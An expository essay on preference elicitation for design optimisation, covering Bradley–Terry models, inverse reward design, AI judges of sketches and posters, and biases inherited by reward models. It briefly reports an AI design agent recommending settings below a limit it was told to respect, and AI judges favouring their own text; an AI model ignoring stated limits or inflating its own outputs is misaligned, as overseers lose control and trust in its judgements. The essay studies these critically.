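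Each wearer made 20 comparisons, and sessions averaged about 21 minutes. Afterwards, without being told that the test had begun, the wearers compared the optimised profile with random ones and chose it 90.7 percent of the time. In further tests with two or three of the wearers, walking with the device took about 15 percent less energy than walking without it.

These are good results for 20 answers, but random profiles are a weak baseline. When a random profile resembled the optimised one, the wearers were less likely to prefer the optimised one, so the loop probably found a good range of settings rather than the single best one. The wearers were also healthy, in their twenties, and used to the device. The exoskeleton is meant to help people who have trouble walking, who may answer less consistently or tire sooner.

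The fitted u describes only how much one person likes various values of six numbers at one walking speed. It does not represent balance, tiredness or sore hips, though all of these presumably affected the answers. The researchers ran the whole procedure again for each speed, and different people ended up with different profiles.

### Dividing the work between people and programs

The exoskeleton's wearers could feel whether a setting was bad, but users can't detect many of a product's faults. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) therefore left the engineering of a car wheel to a program and asked people only about its shape. Nine settings defined the spokes, which gave 2,450,000 possible wheels. The program used geometric rules to remove wheels with gaps or protrusions,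 then simulated a load and removed wheels for which the calculation broke down. This left 30,502 wheels, about one in 80. The researchers then trained a neural network to describe these wheels with five numbers instead of nine, so that a search over the five would mostly produce wheels that could exist.

Forty people used both versions. The screen showed a target wheel and four suggestions, and the participant picked the suggestion closest to the target. They did this 20 times for each of ten targets, and a choice took between five and six seconds. With the five numbers, the final wheels resembled the target more closely on average, and far more of the suggestions were feasible. Screening the designs first therefore made people's choices more useful, because they wasted fewer on impossible wheels.

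Owaki and colleagues gave their participants a target, so the study measures how well software can find a shape someone already has in view. It doesn't show how well the method works for a person still deciding what she likes. They also mention an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues, in which Bayesian optimisation led novice designers to better solutions but left them feeling less in control of the work.

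Professionals' judgements can be harder to predict. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) fitted a utility function u to experts' rankings of possible drugs, using four properties such as how tightly a molecule binds to its target and how long it lasts in the body. In preliminary results, the function correctly predicted about 80 percent of choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors may come from experts choosing inconsistently, and some from things they cared about besides the four properties.

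The same mathematics can also be used for questions that don't involve values. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) treat an expert's comparisons as noisy evidence about a quantity that instruments can measure. If planners say which of two bus networks will carry more passengers, they are making a prediction that a ticket count can prove wrong, and a function fitted to their answers is a model of ridership. If they are instead asked which network is better, no count can prove them wrong, and the fitted function is a model of what they value.

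### People who don't have a fixed preference

The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that a fixed u lies behind the answers. Suppose a council chooses network A over B, B over C, and C over A. No u can make all three choices more likely than not. The best fit gives the three networks the same value and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair. An indifferent council would produce the same fit, so the model can't distinguish it from a council that weighs different things in each comparison.

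In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue that in practice people change their goal partway through, give circular answers, or have no preference yet, and that most methods treat all of this as random error. They compared six ways of asking for feedback in a study where 360 people judged text summaries and the colours of images. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people rank them, mark how far apart they are, and say "I don't know". This gathers more information from each answer, but it can't create a preference in someone who hasn't formed one.

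Designers often change their minds as they work. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (Oulasvirta, 2021) describes goals that are tacit at first and become more definite as the design progresses. Most tools require designers to state the goal separately from the work, before the work has made it clear to them.

### Assistants with a model of the user

Alternatively, an AI can infer people's goals by watching them design. De Peuter and Kaski built such an assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022). One of their test problems is planning a day trip. The user changes the plan one step at a time, and before each step the assistant may suggest a change, such as adding a museum. The user can ignore the suggestion.

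The assistant interprets her reaction with a model of how she decides. She first picks the best change she can think of, with better changes more likely to occur to her. Then she compares the suggestion with her own idea, and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(Q(suggestion) − Q(own idea)))

Here Q is how good she expects the trip to be after the change, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. This is the Bradley–Terry rule again, applied to a choice she makes while working. The model also has settings for her biases. One, according to HIIT's *Next-gen AI designers won’t crush human creativity*, is anchoring, a tendency to stick to a familiar plan. If she turns down the museum, she may dislike museums, or she may be reluctant to change the plan at all. The assistant gives each explanation a probability and revises it as she reacts to more suggestions.

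In simulations, an assistant that inferred biases in this way gave better results than one that didn't, and better results than software that first learned the user's goal and then planned on its own. De Peuter estimates that it saved about a third of the user's effort. But the users were simulated, so the experiments show what happens when people behave roughly as the model predicts. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that observation can't always separate biases from goals, as with the residents who avoid the night bus.

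This assistant contains more knowledge of people than a fitted u does, because it represents how the user thinks as well as what she wants. The extra knowledge takes a lot of work to build. De Peuter expects that work to be worthwhile in fields such as drug design, where a company can reuse the system many times, but not for a single handbag or car. By the same reasoning, it would be worthwhile for a consultancy that plans bus networks for a hundred cities, but not for a city that redesigns its own network once in 20 years.

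### Treating a written objective as evidence

People's instructions can also be evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, where it does well. When the robot later encounters lava, which her objective doesn't mention, it may drive straight through if it takes the objective literally.

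Inverse reward design replaces the literal reading with an inference. It assumes that Alice was likely to write an objective if that objective led to good behaviour, by her real standards, in the places she had in mind:

P(written objective | real objective) ∝ e^(β × real value of the resulting behaviour in the test setting)

β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot works backwards from the objective she wrote to the real objectives that would have made it a sensible thing to write. Every objective that scores grass and dirt correctly remains plausible, however it scores lava, because there was no lava where she tested. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, so it plans for the worst of the objectives that are still plausible and drives around the lava.

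The same inference would help with the cemetery that a fast bus network might cut off. Suppose that every network the engineers looked at while writing their objective served the cemetery. Including the cemetery in the objective wouldn't have changed how those networks ranked, so leaving it out doesn't show that nobody cares about it. If a new network drops the cemetery and scores 1 point higher, the real change is +1 if the cemetery doesn't matter and −9 if it is worth 10 points. A program that plans for the worst case would therefore keep the stop, while one that takes the objective literally would drop it.

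In simulations, the robots that made this inference entered lava less often than the literal ones, even when they had no lava detector and saw the ground only as 50 raw numbers. The method worked much less well when Alice's objective depended on a classifier that could recognize only grass, dirt and targets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot this cautious avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. In a city, it would reject a cable car because nobody had considered one. They suggest that the robot should ask its designer about what it is unsure of, so the method would again rely on feedback.

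### Learning from people who teach

What people do can serve as feedback, as well as what they write. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Each sees the state of the world and what the other does. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it.

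"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She acts first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. When θ is 0.51, she likes paperclips very slightly more, so the best choice for her own step is to make two paperclips. The robot can then conclude only that θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely to begin with, its best guess is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own step, but a robot that expects to be taught can take this as a sign that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

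Planners can teach in the same way. A planner who wants both speed and access may choose a balanced network as her example, even though she would slightly prefer a faster one, because the balanced one shows that she cares about both.

The lesson works only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines what happens when it doesn't. A literal person does the task well, while a pedagogic person acts to teach. A literal robot takes actions at face value, while a pedagogic robot looks for a lesson in them. The paper proves that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Software that misses a lesson is therefore safer than software that finds one where none was intended.

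Both methods need a model of how people express what they want. In inverse reward design, this model is an assumption about how engineers write their objectives, and in the cooperative game it is the person's strategy. If the model is wrong, the software will infer the wrong values from good instructions. These methods can correct omissions that a literal program would act on, but they need more knowledge of people than that program does.

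### What users can't see

Whatever model the software uses, users can judge only the effects they see or feel. A resident comparing two maps can assess the routes and waiting times, but she can't tell whether the buses will be full in five years or how well the network will serve a district she has never visited. The exoskeleton's wearers knew how each setting felt over a short walk, but not how a year of use would affect their hips. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the answers would still leave out the effects that users can't observe.

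Planners can make some hidden effects visible, for instance by simulating the crowding and printing it beside the map, but somebody has to decide which effects are worth printing. Checks written in advance can cover other effects, as with the wheels, but they are also incomplete. Owaki and colleagues left cornering, impacts and metal fatigue out of their simulated load, and they warn that a narrow check may also exclude unusual designs that are worth having. Passengers will discover some of the remaining effects once the buses are running. That is soon enough for a bus route, which can still be changed, but too late for a tunnel that has already been dug.

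Whether feedback is an alternative to an internal model depends on what the software does with it. If a council picks from a list of undominated networks, or a planner looks at networks and chooses which to breed, people do the judging and the software has no model of values. If the software uses the feedback to fit a function that predicts choices nobody has made yet, it has a model, though it can be very small. In the transit example, three answers produced a rough estimate of a single number. Liu and colleagues' 20 comparisons, each with three possible answers, provided at most about 32 bits of information. Both models are too narrow to be used to judge other kinds of design, such as a hospital.

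A model built only from one user's answers can't contain much more than those answers and its engineers' assumptions. Some systems use even less feedback. In Stewart and colleagues' system, the designer comments once, asking for a more tree-like structure, and an AI judge then scores every later version without her. The judge can't learn from one comment what a person would accept as tree-like, so it has to rely on what it learned from other people's words and pictures.

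## Models that predict human verdicts on designs

The AI judge in Stewart and colleagues' system is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes pictures as input. If models like this can predict people's verdicts, a design system could have an evaluator that doesn't tire and needs very few answers from users. Several groups have measured how well the models' verdicts match people's, and the results depend on which quality people are judging and whose verdict counts as correct.

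### Experts and AI judges on the same sketches

*AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with engineering experts on two sets of early design sketches. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each of 934 milk frother sketches from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. Three experts had rated 143 smartphone holder sketches for uniqueness and "technical goodness", meaning how well a design suits its manufacturing process.

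The researchers built five judges from OpenAI models. Every judge received the design task, the quality to rate and the scale. They differed in what else they received:

- The judge without examples was GPT-4o, and it saw only the sketch.
- The text judge, also GPT-4o, read descriptions of nine other sketches with their expert ratings, and then a description of the new sketch.
- The text-and-image judge received the same material plus a picture of the new sketch.
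- The last two judges received the same material as the text-and-image judge, but used o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer.

The researchers did not retrain the models. They chose nine example sketches that covered the whole scale and on which the two experts agreed. They repeated everything three times with different examples.

Nine tests then compared each judge with each expert. Two measured agreement beyond chance, and one measured the average error in points. Two more measured whether the judge rated too high or too low overall and how widely the differences spread. An equivalence test checked whether the average difference was reliably smaller than one point, and another test checked for any detectable difference. The last two compared how the raters ordered the sketches and how much their top-rated sketches overlapped. For most tests, the pass mark was the two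 experts' score with each other, with 20 percent leeway.

The table shows how many of the nine tests the judges passed on the milk frothers, averaged over the three runs. The first figure compares the judges with one expert, and the second compares them with the other.

| Quality | GPT-4o without examples | o3 with nine examples | The three novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2 and 3 | 4 and 7 | 3–4 and 4–5 |
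| Uniqueness | 2 and 2 | 7.7 and 7 | 5–9 and 3–9 |
| Drawing quality | 7.3 and 8 | 4.3 and 8.7 | 2–5 and 8 |

Nine examples helped a lot with judging uniqueness and somewhat with creativity. GPT-4o needed none to judge drawing quality, presumably because it is visible in the picture. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models approach expert level on these three qualities, and estimate that using one would cut the cost of rating 1,000 sketches by about 78 percent.

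But a judge can reach "expert level" while agreeing only weakly with experts. Agreement is usually measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On creativity, kappa between the two experts was only 0.24, so about 0.19 was enough for a judge to pass. In one run, o3 reached 0.24 with the second expert, and its ratings differed from hers by 1.08 points on average, compared with 1.26 between the two experts. o3 therefore predicted her ratings better than the first expert did, but neither predicted them well.

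Some of the tests are also easy to pass. One novice's creativity ratings had a kappa of −0.06 with the first expert's, slightly worse than chance, but passed the equivalence test. A judge that gave every sketch the expert's average rating would pass it too. Another novice's ranking was unrelated to the first expert's but scored 0.56 on the overlap of top sketches, while the two experts scored 0.58 with each other. The measure probably counts large top sets as well as small ones, and any two raters' large sets must mostly overlap.

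Some arithmetic shows what this accuracy would be worth to a design system. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 milk frothers and o3 picks the most creative. Its ranking in that run had a correlation of 0.26 with the second expert's. If scores and quality follow bell curves, the top score out of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected quality is the correlation times that:

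0.26 × 3.24 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean

That is about as good as the expert's 200th favourite. The other expert's pick would rank about 250th. On the uniqueness of the smartphone holders, o3 had a correlation of 0.55 with one expert, which would raise its pick to about 40th. A judge like this is useful for discarding weak designs, but not for finding the best one.

### Usefulness

Of the four qualities, usefulness comes closest to what people usually mean by a better milk frother. In their abstract, Edwards and colleagues describe AI judging as near expert level on uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality, but do not include usefulness. On usefulness, the five AI judges passed on average between 2.3 and 3.7 of the nine tests against the first expert, and between 1.3 and 1.7 against the second. The novices did about as badly. Edwards and colleagues also claim in the abstract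 that the reasoning models consistently beat two of the three novices on every quality, but the best AI judge beat only one novice against the second expert's usefulness ratings.

The experts agreed most about usefulness. This partly explains the poor results, because the pass marks rise with the experts' agreement, so a judge could predict usefulness exactly as well as creativity and still pass fewer tests. The pass marks don't explain why the o3 judge rated the frothers as more useful than either expert did, when the two experts' ratings showed no detectable difference in level. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by specialist rules of thumb that a few examples can't convey.

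The results for technical goodness fit this suggestion. The third expert passed all nine tests against each of the other two, while o3 passed 5 and 7.3, and o1 passed 2 and 2.7. A judge can often recognise an unusual idea from a sketch, but has to work out what would happen if somebody used or made the design to see that a frother would be awkward to clean or a phone holder hard to make. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. On this evidence, a city should trust an AI judge much more on whether a bus map looks original than on whether the network would be useful.

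A model's ratings can also match people's for the wrong reasons, so *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) compares how people and models judge the similarity of designs rather than their quality. People answered questions of the form "is sketch A closer to B than to C?", and the researchers turned the answers into an ordinal embedding, a kind of map on which similar designs lie close together. They compared it with the maps that language models form from descriptions or pictures. Maps based on text alone matched more of the people's individual answers than maps that also used pictures, although text seemed to miss some details that people notice. Edwards and colleagues similarly found that pictures of the nine examples added nothing to the descriptions. But a model that groups designs as people do may still fail to predict which ones they prefer,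 since two bus maps can look almost identical even when only one of the networks connects with the trains.

### A taste for tree-like structures

Stewart and colleagues gave their AI judge a more active role by using its scores to help steer the design. The two problems were a desk stand for a phone (Set A) and a cantilever beam (Set B), which is fixed at one end and carries a load at a single point. In both, the designer asked for tree-like branching. One AI agent looked at pictures of the structure from six sides and changed the settings of the topology optimisation, such as the amount of material. A different model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the agent used the scores and the record of earlier attempts to try again. The researchers ran each problem ten times, with four revisions per run.

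In six of the ten runs on each problem, at least one design satisfied the designer. Without the pictures and the record of earlier attempts, only one run in ten succeeded on the phone stand. Feedback seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison removed several kinds at once, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. A run also needed only one satisfactory design to succeed, so somebody still had to pick out the good one.

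The judge didn't have to guess the designer's taste from nothing. The researchers gave it a written scale that ran from "extremely simple" to "extremely complex", with more branching and more levels of hierarchy scoring higher. Four people scored the same pictures with the same instructions. Here is how often pairs of raters agreed:

| | Phone stand (Set A) | Cantilever beam (Set B) |
|---|---|---|
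| Two people, same score | 40–66% | 40–46% |
| A person and the AI judge, same score | 30–32% | 10–25% |
| Two people, kappa | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| A person and the AI judge, kappa | 0.12 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.02 |

On the phone stand, the AI judge agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. On the beam, it agreed with them about as often as expected by chance, even though its average score was 3.00 and theirs was 2.97. The similar averages hid the disagreement about individual designs, as they can in the equivalence test. The AI judge gave 89 percent of its beam scores between 2 and 4, and often gave a 3 to designs that people thought poor. People's scores for the beam also improved over the revisions, while the AI judge's stayed roughly flat.

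The disagreements went in both directions. In one run on the phone stand, the judge gave its highest score to the last structure, which had the most branches, but the designer rejected it because the branches looked disordered. This looks like an ordinary fault in a written objective, since a structure can have many branches without looking like a tree. In another run, the judge marked down a final revision that the researchers thought still met the request.

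Stewart and colleagues argue that the judge's scores are still good enough to point the revisions in the right direction. That is plausible for the phone stand, where the average scores from people and from the judge rose together, but less plausible for the beam. Their judge was a fairly small open model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and a stronger one might agree with people more often.

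### Applying a criterion or giving a general impression

An AI judge that agrees with people may still not be judging what they asked it to judge. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on pictures from computer vision papers, which often show the outputs of competing methods side by side and claim that one is best on a named criterion, such as sharpness or the completeness of a surface. The researchers turned 309 such comparisons into multiple-choice questions, hid the method names, and counted each paper's claim as the correct answer. The best of 21 AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the claimed winner 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.2 percent for guessing.

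They then replaced every question with "Which output is better overall?" for six of the judges. The judges kept between 86 and 97 percent of their accuracy, which should have dropped a lot if they had been applying the criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, fell from 70.9 percent in a fresh run to 63.8 percent.

These percentages understate the criterion's importance because they include the accuracy that guessing would provide. Without the criterion, Gemini's lead over guessing fell from 38.7 points to 31.6, so it kept about 82 percent of its lead. Across the six judges, the share kept ranged from 54 to 93 percent. The criterion helped at least some judges, but most could predict most of the winners without it.

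All six judges needed the pictures, since they scored close to chance when given blank images. Whatever general impression they formed, it was more than a preference for clean images, because the best automatic measure of image quality picked the claimed winner only 41.7 percent of the time.

They may still have applied the criteria. The claimed winner is always the paper's own method or a variant of it, and researchers tend to publish methods that are better in several ways. In the transit example, network A dominates B, so a judge should choose A whether the council asks about speed, access or overall quality. Only a pair like A and C, where C is faster and A is more accessible, shows whether the judge applies the criterion. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such pairs and propose a new set of questions in which two criteria favour different outputs.

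Training a small model on thousands of similar questions raised its accuracy on unseen papers from 50.4 to 61.0 percent, but didn't make it more sensitive to the criterion. It was no less accurate when the researchers asked only which output was better overall. The training rewarded the model for choosing the winner, and a general impression can be enough for that.

Two human raters who saw the same pictures chose the claimed winner 62.5 and 68.2 percent of the time on the questions both were willing to answer. This is close to the best judge's score, though the raters had seen the full wording of each question. On the 47 questions where both raters chose the claimed winner, Gemini still chose a different picture about one time in five.

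The difference matters for a design system when its users change the standard. Suppose a council that used to care mostly about speed decides to put access first. A judge that applies the stated criterion will move A above C, while a judge with a fixed general impression will keep ranking the networks as before. The second judge's past agreement with the council would not have revealed this problem.

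### Nine criteria and ten designers

Graphic design is a good field for testing judges on separate criteria, because a poster can have excellent lettering and ugly colours. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid ten professional designers to compare posters, logos, invitations and other work from four image generators. Five designers judged style, including mood, colour harmony and typography. The other five judged whether the images followed the brief, for instance whether the requested colours appeared and the text was correct. There were nine criteria in total, including an overall verdict for each group. For each brief, a designer compared the four images two at a time.

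The researchers tested nine ready-made AI models on these comparisons. None agreed with the majority of the five designers more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A small model that the researchers trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1 percent. They estimated a ceiling of 74.1 percent from how well a single designer's ratings match the panel's. The trained model's improvement over guessing was therefore a little less than half of what that ceiling allows.

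The ceiling is low because the designers often disagreed. They agreed more than random raters would, but only about as much as people agree about sushi or films, and less than they agree about the quality of photographs. Their rankings were roughly twice as consistent for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony. They disagreed even about whether an image contained something the brief hadn't asked for. Yet Zhu and colleagues found no circular choices in the data they released, so each designer seems to have had a consistent opinion about each set of images, even though the designers disagreed with one another.

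If so, there may be no single human verdict for a model to predict. *DesignPref* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 12,000 comparisons of app and web interfaces by 20 professional designers. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the project fits models to individual designers. This helps a designer who wants software that shares her taste, but not a city council, whose members would still have to agree on a network even if each had an accurate model of their own preferences.

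The answers people are allowed to give also limit what a model can learn. A Bradley–Terry preference model can predict which of two networks a council will choose without representing that the council thinks both are terrible. In *DesignSense*, Gopal, Jain and colleagues (2026) let people comparing two page layouts answer that the left is better, the right is better, both are good or both are bad. The last two answers provide information about absolute quality, which a design system needs to decide when to stop searching or when to tell its users that it has found nothing worth building.

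Other researchers have replaced human judges entirely with AI models. *PosterReward* (2026) describes about 70,000 poster comparisons judged by a panel of three AI models, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Using three models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against errors they share. In Vu and colleagues' tests, all 21 judges got the same ten questions wrong by the paper's standard, and on these a median of 17 chose the same wrong picture. Some human raters made the same choices, so the judges may sometimes have been right. Either way, the judges' verdicts were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained on such a panel's verdicts learns to predict AI verdicts on posters, and somebody still has to check how closely these match human ones.

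### Whether a good predictor has a model of human values

Suppose these gaps closed, and a program predicted people's verdicts on designs as well as people do. Would it then have a model of human values? Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued about a more general version of this question in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. His argument was roughly this:

1. Writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, had treated it as a hard problem to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person does.
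2. GPT-4 can do this nearly as well as an ordinary person when somebody describes the outcomes to it.
3. People can question GPT-4 openly and use its answers, so they now have something close to such a function.
4. This part of the problem has therefore turned out to be easier than those writers expected.

The transit example shows why this is appealing. An engineer could describe the fast network that cuts off the cemetery and ask a language model what residents would dislike about it. The answer would very probably include the effect on mourners, even though nobody had put the cemetery in the objective.

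Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a capable AI to be ignorant of what people want. They thought the hard part was getting an AI to act on that knowledge. Barnett had already granted that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. He claimed only that GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes they would consider good. The two sides also disagreed about what the earlier writers had meant, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

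In a design system, engineers can partly separate knowledge from action. If a search program ranks bus networks by a language model's scores, it will select high-scoring networks whether or not the model cares about bus passengers. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but it makes Goodhart's law more important, because the scores have to be accurate for the networks an intensive search finds as well as the ones people usually propose. Stewart and colleagues' search made only four revisions, yet one run ended with a structure that the judge ranked highest and the designer rejected. A search through a million networks would find many more such designs.

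The separation is also less clean when a language model proposes the designs. The same researchers told their design agent not to reduce one setting, the filter radius, below 1.5. In one run it recommended 1.0 and then 0.5, and cited the rule correctly only in the third revision, although the instruction had been in its input all along. This may have been a lapse of attention rather than a conflicting goal, but it shows that a system can have information about what people want without acting on it.

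Barnett's second step is also harder to defend for designs than for everyday moral questions. People have written much more about kindness and theft than about which of two milk frothers would be easier to clean. The results for usefulness suggest that a model can encode people's general preference for things that work and still fail to identify which things do. A better understanding of people might not fix this, because the model may lack information about the products themselves.

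Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that a system represents what people value. Like the gauge that checks drilled holes, a judge of bus networks could agree with people for years without representing their reasons, because it had learned what maps of good networks look like. Changing the circumstances would be a better test. If most residents of one district are over 80, a judge with some representation of what passengers want should give step-free stops more weight there without being told to. A judge that relies on appearance would rank the networks as before. This test resembles the one Vu and colleagues propose, but it changes the facts instead of the question.

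Finally, a perfect predictor of verdicts would be a model of approval. It would correctly predict that the resident with a line past her door approves of the bus map, even though the bus comes only once an hour. To learn about her actual preference, engineers would have to have the program predict what she would say if she knew the timetable, then show her the timetable and check the prediction. The studies of sketches, structures and posters didn't include a step like this, because their raters judged pictures. Stewart and colleagues printed several of their phone stands, but the four people who scored the designs saw only images.

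## How human bias enters the judgement

A program that predicted people's verdicts perfectly would predict their mistakes too. To see where the mistakes come from, it helps to split a rating into three parts:

rating = value + bias + noise

Value is the rating that would match a person's actual preference. Bias is an error that pushes the ratings of certain designs in the same direction every time. Noise is an error that varies from one rating to the next and averages to zero.

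Suppose a city asks residents to rate two plans for its bus network out of ten. Plan A deserves a 6.0 and is presented as a plain map. Plan B deserves only a 5.5, but its handsome drawings of shelters and trees add 0.8 to its ratings on average. B therefore averages 6.3 and beats A, even though A is the better plan.

Asking more residents makes the city more likely to choose the wrong plan, B, because averaging more ratings reduces the noise but leaves the error of 0.8. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and one resident rates both plans, B comes out ahead about 56 percent of the time. If 100 residents rate both and the city averages their ratings, B wins about 92 percent of the time, and with 1,000 residents it wins almost always.

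### What a search does with polish

A design system compares far more than two plans. Suppose that, ignoring noise, each plan's rating is the sum of its quality and its polish, which are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. On average, quality and polish then contribute to the top-rated plan's lead in proportion to their variances.

| Standard deviation of quality and of the polish bonus | Plans searched | Winner's lead over the average plan in quality | Winner's lead from polish |
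|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.74 |

The larger search finds a more polished winner in both cases. The lower rows are more like the later rounds of an evolutionary search, when the candidates are about equally good and their ratings differ mostly because of polish.

Quality still rises in this example because polish doesn't make a plan worse. If the city pays for the shelters by running fewer buses, polished plans will tend to be worse. With the spreads in the lower rows and a correlation of −0.67 between quality and polish, the top-rated of 1,000 plans is about 0.2 points worse than an average plan, and choosing from more plans makes the result worse still.

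### Whose ratings they are

Ratings can mislead a city even if every rater is right about what she wants. Suppose half the residents are over 60, and 70 percent of them prefer the accessible network A to the fast network C, while 35 percent of the younger half prefer A. A vote of the whole city would favour A by 52.5 percent to 47.5. But if the city collects its ratings through a phone app and only 20 percent of the raters are over 60, A gets 42 percent and loses.

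The choice of human raters may also have biased language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models that companies had tuned on human ratings leaned to the left, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. This doesn't prove that the choice of raters caused the bias, because the models could also have picked up opinions from the text they learned from before anyone rated their answers.

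### Errors that raters share

A better sample wouldn't help with mistakes that nearly everybody makes, such as judging an idea more creative because it is drawn well. Barry Kudrowitz and colleagues showed people the same product ideas drawn with more and less skill, and reported in 2012 that a better drawing made an idea more likely to rank among the most creative. Edwards and colleagues gave drawing quality its own scale, but a good drawing can still raise the creativity score.

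Another error lowers ratings of creative ideas. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo made some participants feel uncertain by telling them that a lottery would decide whether they got extra money. Participants said they valued creative ideas, but in a timed word-sorting test, the uncertain ones linked unpleasant words with creativity more readily than with practicality. In a second experiment, participants wrote an essay arguing either that problems have one correct solution or that they have several. They then rated an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot. Those who had argued for one correct solution found the shoe less creative than the others did.

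One shoe is weak evidence about designs in general, and psychologists dispute how accurately timed sorting tests measure attitudes. If the effect is real, though, people judge unusual designs more harshly when they feel unsure of themselves, as most councils voting on a tram line must. Together with a preference for polish, this would push a search towards attractive versions of what people already know.

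### What the base model brings

Preference models can pick up bias from the language models they are built on, as well as from the raters. Engineers usually start with a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and adjust it until it predicts people's choices. AI companies call the result a reward model. If the language model already favours some values, the adjustment may not remove that bias.

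Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They compared the scores for words that psychologists class under agency, which is about achieving one's own goals ("success"), or communion, which is about relationships ("friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma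 version to forms of "Love".

The researchers found the same difference in Llama and Gemma before any training on preferences. To see whether such training removes it, they trained reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset largely removed it, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same number. Another group's models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped to preserve it.

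Both models learned from the same comparisons, so the difference between them can't come from the raters. The results don't show which model is wrong, because the question has no right answer. Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, not designs, so their results may not apply to bus networks. But a city that trained a judge on 5,000 pairs of networks would be using a small fraction of the data needed to close the gap between Llama and Gemma, so it should expect some of the base model's leanings to remain.

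AI judges have other biases that have little to do with the merits of what they judge. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described judges' tendency to favour answers in certain positions, long answers, and possibly their own answers. Position still affects judgements. The best judge that Vu and colleagues tested for this chose the same picture in every order on only 64.7 percent of questions. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that the better language models were at recognising their own text, the more highly they rated it. This would be a problem for a city that used one model both to propose networks and to rank them.

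### Why nobody can simply subtract the bias

If the city knew that polish adds 0.8, it could subtract 0.8 from B's rating. But it sees only a rating of 6.3, which fits a value of 5.5 and a bias of 0.8. The rating fits a value of 6.3 and no bias equally well, if residents have good reasons to like shelters and trees. It also fits a value of 7.0 and a bias of −0.7, if residents distrust anything that looks like advertising.

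The difficulty goes well beyond ratings, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is the procedure, errors included, that turns what she wants into what she does. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π completely still can't work out R, because for any R at all there is some p that produces the same behaviour. Take the residents who avoid the night bus. At least three odd explanations fit everything they do:

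- They want nothing, and their planner would produce the same behaviour whatever they wanted.
- They are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, so they must dislike the night bus.
- They are perfectly irrational and always do the opposite of what they want, so they must love it.

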